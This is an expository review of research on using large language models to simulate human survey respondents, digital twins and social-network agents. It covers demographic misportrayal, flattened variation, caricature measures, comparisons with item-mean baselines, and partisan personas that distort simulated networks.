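In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) gave four models only an identity label, telling them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, all from 2023. The 16 identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age group and disability.

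The models and 3,200 human participants answered questions in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of a given group in American society. Others covered political topics, such as immigration or healthcare, on which the groups' real survey answers differed most. For each group, the researchers collected answers from members speaking for themselves and from outsiders imitating a member, then tested which set the models' answers resembled more. They first removed explicit identity words so that a model couldn't resemble the outsiders merely by repeating "as a woman".

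One of their six measures embeds every answer and finds the insider answer and the outsider answer nearest to each model answer. Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per question for each group. On the question about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, which give 48 comparisons per group, the counts were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for 18- to 26-year-olds and 26 for women.

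The researchers call this misportrayal. When GPT-4 discussed immigration while playing a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision form opinions about immigration for the same reasons as everyone else, but someone imitating them is likely to start from their eyesight.

The models may also resemble the outsiders because both were told to play a member of the group, whereas the insiders simply answered. Anyone asked to speak as a woman, even a woman, may talk more about being one. Giving another group of insiders the same instruction would show how much of the resemblance comes from it. The practical problem remains for modellers, because an agent's prompt is also an instruction to play a role.

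Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that in almost every comparison, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, for example by how hard they made life in America sound, the two GPT models' answers typically fell into only three. When asked about being non-binary, models repeatedly mentioned people ignoring their pronouns, while the human participants included someone who uses both "he" and "they" and someone concerned about who counts as non-binary.

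The categories are the weakest of the four measures of variety, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 avoided the extreme categories, the models would look more uniform than they were. The other three measures compare the wording or meaning of the texts directly, and they mostly agree.

### How training could produce both errors

Models learn from text that rarely states who wrote it. A woman reviewing a drill or complaining about a landlord has no reason to mention her gender, so the model can't connect her opinions with the word "woman". Text that does name a group is often about the group, and outsiders may well have written it. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people fared so badly on the first question because they seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

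For flattening, the researchers blame the quantity that training minimises, cross-entropy, because it rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose 70% of women in the training text favour a policy and 30% oppose it, and the model gives "favour" a probability of q. The average loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

At q = 0.7, the loss is 0.61. If the model exaggerates the majority by setting q to 0.95, the loss rises to 0.93. Training therefore favours the true proportions, and a model that learned them perfectly would reproduce them when sampled at the usual temperature of 1.

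Alignment, the later training that makes a model helpful and harmless, is a more likely cause. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) point to it in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, and Wang and colleagues suspect it too, because the GPT models were especially uniform. But one of the small open models was trained on examples with the moralising removed, and its answers were also too uniform. Part of the flattening may come from the text that models learn from, as misportrayal does. If most text containing "non-binary" concerns pronouns and prejudice, a model that copies this text faithfully will still give a narrower range of answers than non-binary people do.

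### Names, temperature and what they cost

If writers' names appear beside their text more often than their race does, prompting a model with a name should work better than using a group label. Wang and colleagues replaced labels like "Black man" with names that are distinctive in census data, such as Darnell Pierre. Answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to those of people in these groups, though not for Black men on Llama 2. Even the improved answers didn't fully match. Names for White men and women helped less. Names also can't be used for groups they don't identify, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

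A name can also lead a model to make assumptions. Ruth's surname, Okafor, is Nigerian, so a model may give her a family history and a religion that are not in her persona.

At a temperature of 1.4, a setting that makes output more random, GPT-4's answers still varied less than people's by three of the four measures. By the fourth, it used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense.

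Group labels are unnecessary when the goal is just to collect varied ideas, such as ways people might misuse an app. Random personas with pets and favourite meals generally produced a wider range of answers than personas defined by race or gender. They also avoided openings such as "Hey girl!", which GPT-4 used when playing a Black woman. The researchers didn't compare these answers with human ones, so the extra variety may not match that of any real population.

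### Measuring caricature

A persona should sometimes change an answer, since an 80-year-old may have an unusual view of computers. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, therefore call a simulation a caricature only if it shows both individuation and exaggeration. It shows individuation if a classifier can tell the persona's texts from those the model writes for an unspecified "person", and exaggeration if the text is more about the persona than about the topic.

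To measure exaggeration, the researchers have the model write as the persona without a topic and as a "person" on the topic. They find the words that distinguish these two sets of texts and use them to define a direction in embedding space, running from the topic to the persona. The score is

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s is how closely the persona's texts on the topic align with that direction, t is the same measure for the unspecified person's texts on the topic, and p is the same measure for the persona's texts without a topic. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as the unspecified person would, and 1 means that it writes as it would without a topic.

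Suppose an unspecified person's posts about computers are mostly about batteries and processors (t = −0.30), and an 80-year-old's posts on no particular topic are mostly about grandchildren and the old days (p = 0.50). If the 80-year-old's posts about computers are mostly about needing a grandson to explain everything, s might be 0.26, and the score would be 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. If they are mostly about a battery that won't charge, with one mention of large print, s might be −0.14, and the score would be 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20.

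Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, in an online forum and in interviews. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the unspecified person. GPT-4 exaggerated non-binary people, several ethnic groups and conservatives the most, and men and women the least. In interviews, the 80-year-old was also among the five most exaggerated personas. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions, presumably because a broad topic gives the model little to write about besides the persona. A modeller can therefore reduce caricature by asking narrower questions.

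The score compares a model's outputs only with other outputs from the same model, so an accurate simulation will score high if real 80-year-olds talk about their grandchildren whenever computers come up. A low score doesn't rule out stereotyping either. When given no topic, the simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner, yet the personas for women had low scores.

### Gender and age effects beside human ones

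*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) tested gender in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The study simulated 10,000 pairings of players identified only by a title and a surname, such as Ms. Huang or Mr. Wagner. With the largest of five early GPT models, acceptance rose with the size of the offer much as it does among people, who often turn down very unfair splits.

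Gender had a large effect on the results. Men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time. Pairs of men and pairs of women behaved alike. Aher and colleagues connect this with the chivalry hypothesis, the idea that men are more accepting of offers from women. The same pattern would also arise if the model had men accept more offers than women and had everyone accept more offers from women, with the two effects about equal in size.

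The direction of this effect matches one hypothesis about people, but experiments on gender in this game have produced conflicting results with human players. The model's effect is almost certainly too large to hold for people in general. If 60% of men and 20% of women accepted such offers, an experiment with 50 of each would detect the difference nearly every time, and researchers would be unlikely to still disagree about it.

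In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of age in agents and humans. They built agents from respondents over 50 in a large European survey and asked each agent for the chance, from 0 to 100, of living to a target age that depended on the respondent's current age. Older respondents gave lower chances, and so did older agents, even when the persona contained only seven demographic facts. But the agents were too optimistic however much detail the persona contained. This is an easy test, because a model can reproduce the age pattern from general information about mortality, without information about how ageing changes people's outlook.

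Other age effects depend on the model. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had four recent small models rate how people of different races, genders and ages would feel on reading news headlines. The effect of age varied between models and kinds of headline. The models mostly predicted more negative feelings for women than for men, and they predicted more negative feelings for Black personas than for White ones in 82 of 84 statistically significant comparisons. No people rated the headlines, so even the consistent effects may not match how people would feel.

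Flattening, the loss of variation within groups, makes the size of a group difference harder to judge. Suppose older people score 0.2 points higher than younger people on some attitude, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The usual effect size, d, is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which here is 0.2. If a simulation reproduces the 0.2-point difference but halves the standard deviation, d rises to 0.4 and the groups look twice as far apart. A modeller should report the difference in points and the standard deviation separately.

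### Labels in the surveys of 2026

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) measured how labels affect accuracy. Two small open models answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey, once without a persona and once as each of more than 2,300 American respondents, described by up to eight facts such as age, gender, education and religion. Random guessing would match the respondent's answer 27.3% of the time.

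| Model | No persona | Persona | Women, no persona | Women, persona | Men, no persona | Men, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 37.1% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 38.6% | 40.2% | 39.6% | 39.5% |

Overall, personas made no significant difference to either model. The largest changes tended to be in very small groups, such as the sample's four farm owners, where a few answers can change the average a lot.

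Even a perfect model wouldn't gain much from such labels. If 55% of women and 45% of men agree with a statement, someone who knows a respondent's gender can guess the answer correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% without knowing it. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models misunderstood the groups, and better evidence that a list of demographic facts isn't enough for a model to reproduce a particular respondent's answers.

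*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on *SP-ABCBench*, a set of 30 tests based on human studies of security and privacy. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. More elaborate personas had mixed effects. Overall, three kinds with invented life stories or attitudes did about as well as personas with only age, sex, education and income.

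The extra detail sometimes made the agents' answers more uniform. One question was whether people shred or burn personal documents, answered on a scale up to 5. When the persona described a person's general attitude to privacy, 461 of 759 agents gave the top answer, compared with 754 when the researchers tailored the persona to the topic of the test.

The scores for behaviour need care. These tests compare how often agents do something under two conditions, such as revealing personal information on a casual website and on a formal one. If r is the ratio of the two rates, in the order that should put the higher one first, then for r between 1 and 100

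score = 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100

This formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. If 70% of people disclose on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, a simulation that matches those rates exactly scores 54, while one with no effect scores 50. To score above 95, a simulation needs one rate to be more than 63 times the other. The highest scores that Li and colleagues report on behaviour may therefore come from agents that exaggerate the effect of the experimental change.

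### Retirement saving and the interaction of three factors

Garzón and colleagues compared group labels with more detailed information about the same people. Some agents received only a person's country, age, gender, employment, income, education and marital status. Others also received about 175 of the person's survey answers, but never the answer they had to predict. All the agents ran on Qwen3 14B, a fairly small open model, because the survey's privacy rules excluded commercial models.

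The researchers compared simulated and real answers to 15 questions using total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. The distance averaged 0.42 when agents had only group labels and 0.28 when they were given survey answers. Nearly every agent with only labels correctly calculated compound interest on €2,000, which many real respondents got wrong. Agents given survey answers were somewhat less accurate and therefore more realistic.

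The researchers then tried to reproduce an older study of 270 working Americans, which found that people save more for retirement if they know about financial planning, think about the future and tolerate financial risk. The three factors also interacted, so the effect of each depended on the levels of the other two. For this test, the agents came from a different survey, the American General Social Survey, and the detailed ones received an average of 465 answers. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, with "n.s." for effects that were not statistically significant.

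| Effect on saving | People | Seven labels | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Future thinking | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Risk tolerance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.05 (n.s.) |
| Risk tolerance × future thinking | 0.13 | n.s. | −0.09 |
| Knowledge × future thinking | n.s. | n.s. | 0.09 |
| All three together | −0.19 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.09 |

Only agents with survey answers showed a significant interaction among all three factors. It had the same sign as in the human study and was about half as large. But these agents also got the sign of one two-way interaction wrong and showed another that did not appear in the human results. This is weak evidence that they captured how the factors work together.

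Agents given only their age, gender and country did worst. Their scores for future thinking had a standard deviation of 0.16 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.61 for agents with survey answers, so the agents were nearly interchangeable. Risk tolerance even appeared to reduce their saving slightly. Adding four more labels restored much of the variety, but agents of similar age and the same gender still resembled one another more than the agents with survey answers did.

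### When labels are enough for a group average

Researchers who use demographic personas can reply that they want group averages and don't need accurate individuals. The retirement study gives them some support, because agents given seven labels came closer than those given hundreds of answers to the human figures for the separate effects of knowledge, future thinking and risk tolerance.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) collects further evidence on both sides. In one European survey, adding a country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied widely between questions. In market research, a method that converts a model's written reactions into ratings ranked 57 personal-care products by appeal almost as consistently as people do when asked twice, which may be all a company needs to choose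 between toothpastes.

A simulation can estimate each group's average closely and still get the difference between groups wrong. Suppose 51% of women and 49% of men support a policy, but the simulation gives 49% for women and 51% for men. Each average is only two points off, but the gender effect is backwards. Averages can also be less accurate than individual predictions suggest. In Argyle and colleagues' data for 2020, GPT-3 matched 89% of respondents' votes, yet its average probability of a vote for Trump was 47.2%, while 41.2% of respondents voted for him.

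Group labels are most likely to be enough when the outcome depends strongly on the label, when people have written a lot about that connection, and when the researcher has human answers to similar questions from the same groups. Without human answers to check against, a good result from one set-up is weak evidence that another will work. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats the amount of demographic information as one of several choices, along with the model and its temperature, that could change a study's conclusions. Newer models have not necessarily solved the problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), samples from GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

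The defence is weakest for agents that interact, because what happens in a group often depends on its unusual members. If trust in neighbours on a street follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and people lend tools only if their trust exceeds 7, about 16% of residents will lend. In a simulation with the same average but half the standard deviation, only about 2% will.

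## Agents built from 500 survey answers, and the test of individual accuracy

If age, gender and income reveal little about a person's other answers, a modeller can ask that person more questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions each and published the data so that anyone could build digital twins, which are simulated copies of real individuals. Ruth's twin would receive her answers as its persona and answer new questions in her place.

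The participants spent almost two and a half hours on four surveys in early 2025. They answered 14 demographic questions, 279 about personality, 85 that tested knowledge and reasoning, and 34 about economic preferences such as patience and taste for risk. The other 88 questions came from well-known experiments on biases in judgement and from a study of what people would buy at different prices. The researchers asked these 88 questions twice, left the answers out of the personas, and used them to test the twins. For a question with a numerical scale, they measured

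agreement = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 71.7%. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, and dividing by that figure gives the twins a normalised accuracy of about 88%. But random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% when normalised the same way.

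Many of the twins' errors arose because their answers were better informed or better reasoned than people's. Almost 99% gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, so a misleading number shown beforehand did not shift their answers as it shifted people's. About 45% of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu with a 10% risk, compared with only 4% of the twins.

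### New questions for the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part. Each twin, now based on GPT-4.1, received all of its human counterpart's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters.

| What the model received | Agreement | Correlation across people |
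|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random numbers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The questions, without a persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

For each outcome, the researchers correlated the twins' answers with the people's across all participants. The correlation is high when people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. The model without a persona scored above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions. Hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation, but their effect on agreement was too small to distinguish from chance.

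The twins also differed too little from one another. Their answers had a lower standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer the model gave without a persona (17.5% of the scale away) than to the real person's answer (25.2% away).

Twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views, and for those at either extreme of religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data represent some groups better than others. A simpler explanation for the political difference may be that moderates tend to give answers near the average, so any prediction near the average will fit them better than it fits people with strong views.

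### A prediction that fits everyone

The item-mean baseline is the extreme case of this, since it predicts that every person will give the average answer to each question. Suppose Ruth, Daniel and two other neighbours each rate three statements from 0 to 10.

| Person | Most of my neighbours are trustworthy | I enjoy gardening | I would lend my car to a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 6 | 3 |
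| Daniel | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Nora | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Pavel | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Every answer is one point from the average, so the baseline's agreement is 90% for each person. But it predicts the same three numbers for all four neighbours, so its predictions don't show who likes gardening. The next table compares the baseline with two other sets of predictions. The variance ratio is the variance of the predictions for a question divided by the variance of the real answers.

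| Prediction | Agreement | Correlation across people | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average answer for everyone | 90% | None, counted as 0 | 0 |
| Real answers passed round: Ruth gets Daniel's, Daniel gets Nora's, Nora gets Ruth's, Pavel keeps his own | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Each person's own answers, two points too low for trust and two points too high for gardening and the car | 80% | 1 | 1 |

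The last set has the lowest agreement but is the only one that puts the neighbours in the right order.

Calculating a correlation across questions separately for each person would hide the difference. The average answers correlate with Ruth's at 0.96 and with Pavel's at 1 because everyone trusts neighbours more than they would trust a stranger with a car. Park, who led the Smallville study, reported this kind of correlation for agents built from two-hour interviews with real people, as Peng and colleagues point out.

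### The twins against the average

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) applied the item-mean baseline to predictions from four datasets. They calculated each item's average from other participants' answers only, so that the baseline would not have an unfair advantage. They found six earlier studies that had compared simulated answers with each participant's answers over several questions, none of which had included this baseline.

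They also measured how well the models predicted individual differences. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from every human answer and every prediction, then squared the correlation between the two sets of deviations. The result is the share of the variance in the human deviations that the predictions explain.

| Data | Model | Agreement, model | Agreement, item mean | Deviations explained | Spread, model / people |
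|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, 133 questions | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% | 0.63 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, 49 questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% | 0.58 |
| American election survey, 4 questions | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% | 0.99 |
| 40 social-science experiments | Socrates, a model fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% | 0.49 |

The average was more accurate than the model in all four. In *Twin-2K-500*, where the twins' normalised accuracy had been 88%, Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction gave 89.0% for the twins and 92.6% for the average.

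The last column gives the median ratio of standard deviations. Squared, 0.63 becomes a variance ratio of about 0.40. It may seem odd that predictions with too little variety should lose to a prediction with none. But variety only helps if it goes to the right people. If the predictions have the right average, a correlation r with the real answers and a ratio s of standard deviations, then

squared error of the predictions / squared error of the average = 1 + s² − 2rs

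With r = 0.2 and s = 0.63, this comes to 1.14, so the predictions do worse than simply predicting the average. They would do better only if s were below 2r, which is 0.4 here. A simulation whose answers vary as much as people's do (s = 1) needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the average. Making twins more varied to correct the loss of variance will therefore make them less accurate about individuals, unless the extra variety reflects real differences.

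The share of deviations explained is a strict measure, because it also falls when a model's averages are off by different amounts on different questions. The neighbours' answers shifted by two points would score only 22%. Such errors account for little of GPT-4.1's low score, which rose only from 4.4% to 5.7% when Ahn and colleagues subtracted the model's own averages from its predictions. The twins contain very little information about their counterparts, but the 4.4% is not due to chance. When the researchers randomly reassigned the twins among participants 10,000 times, the share never exceeded 0.04%.

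### Noise, and what a persona leaves out

People don't always answer the same question the same way, and no model can predict an answer that depends on someone's mood that morning. Participants in *Twin-2K-500* answered the same 49 questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, so their answers show roughly how much this matters. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable between the two occasions, and 38.8% was noise. A perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with people's answers at √0.612 = 0.78. The twins' 5.3% corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make people look more stable than they are, but that could hardly explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.78.

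The stable part has two components. The first is a person's general tendency, such as Pavel's habit of answering one point below average on everything, and it made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The remaining 54.8 points were specific to the question, like Nora's unusual trust in her neighbours combined with unusual caution about her car. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part.

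According to Ahn and colleagues, richer personas predict less well than hoped because a persona describes somebody in general, so it can help with a particular question only if it records something related to that question. Question-specific differences in the twins' predictions accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten policy questions, but only 0.4 on 29 questions outside the policy task, although the question-specific part of people's answers was almost as stable there. For example, Ruth's party and her views on welfare help to predict her view of a tax, but her scores for extraversion and vocabulary don't help much to predict how she judges a surgeon's decision.

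In Peng and colleagues' studies, the explained share rose from 0.1% without a persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with all earlier answers. With a summary of the psychological measures, it was 2.5%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro gave shares between 2.2% and 3.4%.

The personas seem to lack some of the necessary information, and the models seem to fail to use some of what is there. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple regression on the records behind the personas, and it explained 9.0% of the deviations in Peng and colleagues' studies and 15.4% in *Twin-2K-500*, two to three times as much as the twins did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the target question, but it still fell far below 61%. Most of what makes an answer individual was therefore probably not in the records in a form that a simple regression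 could use.

### The Dutch panel

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used data from a Dutch panel whose members answer surveys year after year. They built personas from information collected before 2023 and predicted later answers, with 500 respondents for each of two tasks. Some personas contained 34 background facts, and others added a written profile based on earlier answers. The most detailed also included the earlier answers most closely related to the new questions. Such answers should help if Ahn and colleagues' explanation is correct.

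It helped, but only a little. These are GPT-5.4's results for the panel's regular questionnaires. The distance between distributions is 0 when the simulated and real answers to a question are distributed identically.

| Persona | Exact matches with the person's answers | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Facts and profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
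| Facts, profile and earlier answers of similar meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result of any model, at 53.6%. The distributions improved much more than the matches did, so Jia and colleagues recommend such personas mainly for estimating how a population's answers are distributed, and advise the most caution when using them to predict individuals.

The study did not compare the personas with a baseline that always predicts the most common human answer, so we don't know whether their 53.6% accuracy would beat it. The comparison seems to matter because the personas were most accurate on questions where people largely agreed and for respondents with common patterns of answers, and a prediction that ignored the individual would also be most accurate in those cases.

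Accuracy hardly differed by gender, age or type of household. This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, who found differences by education, income, politics and religion. Jia and colleagues also grouped respondents with similar answers, first using the real answers and then the simulated ones, and the two groupings had almost nothing in common. A simulated population built from the twins may therefore have roughly the right numbers of trusting people and gardeners but combine these traits in the wrong people.

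### Group results without accurate individuals

As with demographic personas, a correct group result may not require accurate individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found an example among 12 experiments reconstructed from *Twin-2K-500*. People take more risks when a choice is described as losses instead of gains. This effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among twins, although the correlation between people and their twins within each condition was 0.003.

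The twins reproduced other effects badly. An arbitrary number shown beforehand shifted people's estimates by 0.93 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.12. Money already spent influenced people and twins in opposite directions. In the experiment with the highest individual correlation, 0.26, the twins also showed an effect in the wrong direction. So individual accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct group result.

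Individual accuracy becomes important when researchers want to use twins to survey fewer people. If Y is a person's answer and T the twin's, they can estimate the human average as

estimate = average of λT among people with only a twin + average of (Y − λT) among people who also answered

The second average corrects the twins' systematic errors, and λ sets how much weight the twins receive. With unlimited twins, the variance of the estimate falls by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people and their twins. If the correlation is 0.26, a study planned for 1,000 people could get the same precision with 933. If it is 0.028, the median over the experiments, the study would need only about one person fewer.

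### Training on human answers

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. They found that adding facts about the participant to the prompt made practically no difference to predicting individual choices. They also found that training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human choices, and that this effect grows in newer generations of the Qwen models. Further training on human choices might reverse this. Centaur, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as trained on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, predicted human choices better in Binz and colleagues' tests, even on tasks it had not seen (d = 0.28).

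Fine-tuning clearly helps models match human response distributions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites a model that cut the gap to human distributions by up to 46% after training on survey responses from many subgroups. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on about 650,000 examples from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. The models' distributions improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4% to 12%. Some of the improvement in individual predictions could come from better estimates of the average, because the study measured those predictions by error and exact matches.

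The same benchmark shows a trade-off among existing models between predicting individuals and matching the distribution of human answers. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, predicted individuals best of 20 models, but its answers had only 53% of the human standard deviation. Centaur's answers had 93%, and it ranked second for distributions but 18th for individuals.

Ahn and colleagues examined two models fine-tuned on answers from *Twin-2K-500* participants. In Peng and colleagues' studies, fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the variety was attached to the wrong people. The question-specific differences that the model recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance, and its average answers moved further from the human averages. For GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned on 500 personas, the recovered differences fell from 5.7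 points to 0.5 on the *Twin-2K-500* questions.

Both were modest attempts, and Peng and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned model followed instructions less well, so these failures are weak evidence about what better training could achieve. Gains from training can also fail to carry over to new experiments. One version of Socrates, which was trained on 170 experiments, explained 7.6% of individual deviations in the experiments used for training but only 0.7% in new ones, where GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary small model, explained 1.8%.

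*Decoding the Human Factor* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A small Llama model, fine-tuned on people's psychological profiles and their choices in various scenarios, predicted individuals' choices better than the untuned model and about as well as much stronger models given the same Big Five scores. We could learn how much of that improvement comes from predicting differences between individuals by comparing the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common choice in each scenario, and by correlating its predictions with people's choices separately for each scenario.

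## Political identity in simulated social networks

When agents with survey-based personas interact, small errors in each persona can produce a misleading picture of the whole group. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this by deleting a few political sentences from the personas on a simulated social network. With the full personas, Democrats and Republicans formed virtually no ties with each other. Without those sentences, cross-party ties on the same platform approached the rate in real Twitter networks.

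### The platform and its personas

The researchers reused the Twitter-like platform from Larooij and Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). In the main experiments, 500 agents based on GPT-4o-mini interacted for 5,000 steps, with ten runs per condition. At each step, an agent sees ten posts, five from accounts it follows and five from an algorithm that favours the opposing party. It can repost one of them, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's short biography and follower count, and decides whether to follow them.

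Each persona comes from a respondent in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. One persona describes a married, 32-year-old data analyst from California who likes wine tasting and podcasting. It also has three layers of partisan statements:

- Lists of loves and hates. The survey asks people to rate parties, politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. A rating of 90 or more becomes "You love Joe Biden", and one of 10 or less becomes "You hate Donald Trump".
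- Party: "You are a strong Democrat."
- Vote: "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020."

The researchers removed the lists first, then the party, then the vote. With all three gone, the data analyst still considers herself slightly liberal and names health care and race relations among the country's most important problems.

### Which removals mattered

*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) is a short first version of the study. According to its abstract, agents formed cross-party ties after "certain ablations", without losing their "political identification". Removing the lists alone did not change cross-party ties, which counts against reading this to mean that the agents kept their party and lost only the lists.

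| Statements removed | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Judgements of the other party and willingness to follow its members | Cross-party ties in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points wider than in the survey | As partisan as possible, or nearly so | Virtually none |
| Lists | Matches the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Lists and party | Narrower than in the survey | Less partisan | Largest increase; Republicans near the real rate |
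| Lists, party and vote | Narrower than in the survey | Less partisan still | Democrats near the real rate too |

The middle columns come from a questionnaire the agents answered before the simulation. With full personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. After all three removals, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party.

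The "real rate" in the last column is 21.5%, the share of cross-party connections among about 4,000 American state legislators on Twitter. A second benchmark is the cross-party rate among Twitter users who follow politicians, which was 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives. Neither group is typical of ordinary users.

Michailidis and colleagues also measured segregation with the E-I index, which compares ties between the parties (external) with ties within them (internal):

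E-I = (external − internal) / (external + internal)

The index is −1 when no ties cross party lines and 0 when half do. The paper describes the change as a move towards almost full integration. But among the legislators, 21.5% of ties cross party lines, which gives an index of −0.57, so a network that matched theirs would still be strongly divided.

No version of the persona passed every test. Warmth matched the survey when the persona omitted only the lists, but it was too low in the versions where Democratic agents followed enough Republicans. Republican agents were more reluctant than Democratic ones to follow opponents, which resembles the observational Twitter data but contradicts a field experiment in which both parties favoured their own side equally.

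The removals also weakened the link between how partisan an agent was and how often others reposted it. The researchers describe this as engagement with less polarising content. The link was already weak, as Larooij and Törnberg had found a correlation of 0.09 on the same platform, so partisanship accounted for less than 1% of the variation in reposts. The measure of partisanship is also indirect, because it uses the agent's original survey ratings rather than the content of its posts. An agent whose persona no longer mentions a party probably writes less partisan posts, which would weaken the correlation even if other agents' tastes stayed the same.

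### A persona as a standing instruction

Removing the partisan statements only from the public biographies had little effect. The agent's own persona, which the program includes in every prompt, mattered more.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience, or how prominent a fact is when someone makes a decision. People answering a survey give a position on every topic, whether or not they care about it. Somebody who rates a gun-rights organisation at 5 out of 100 may not think about it for months. In the prompt, the rating becomes a statement that the agent hates the organisation, and the model receives that statement at every step, even when the post is about a football match. If Ruth's prompt named her party and Daniel's, both might affect the model's response when he asked to borrow the ladder, though a real neighbour would hardly think of either party.

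Another test fits this explanation. The researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. This did not reduce political division. But as the political statements disappeared, agents increasingly sorted themselves by their attitude to soccer, though never as strongly as they had by party.

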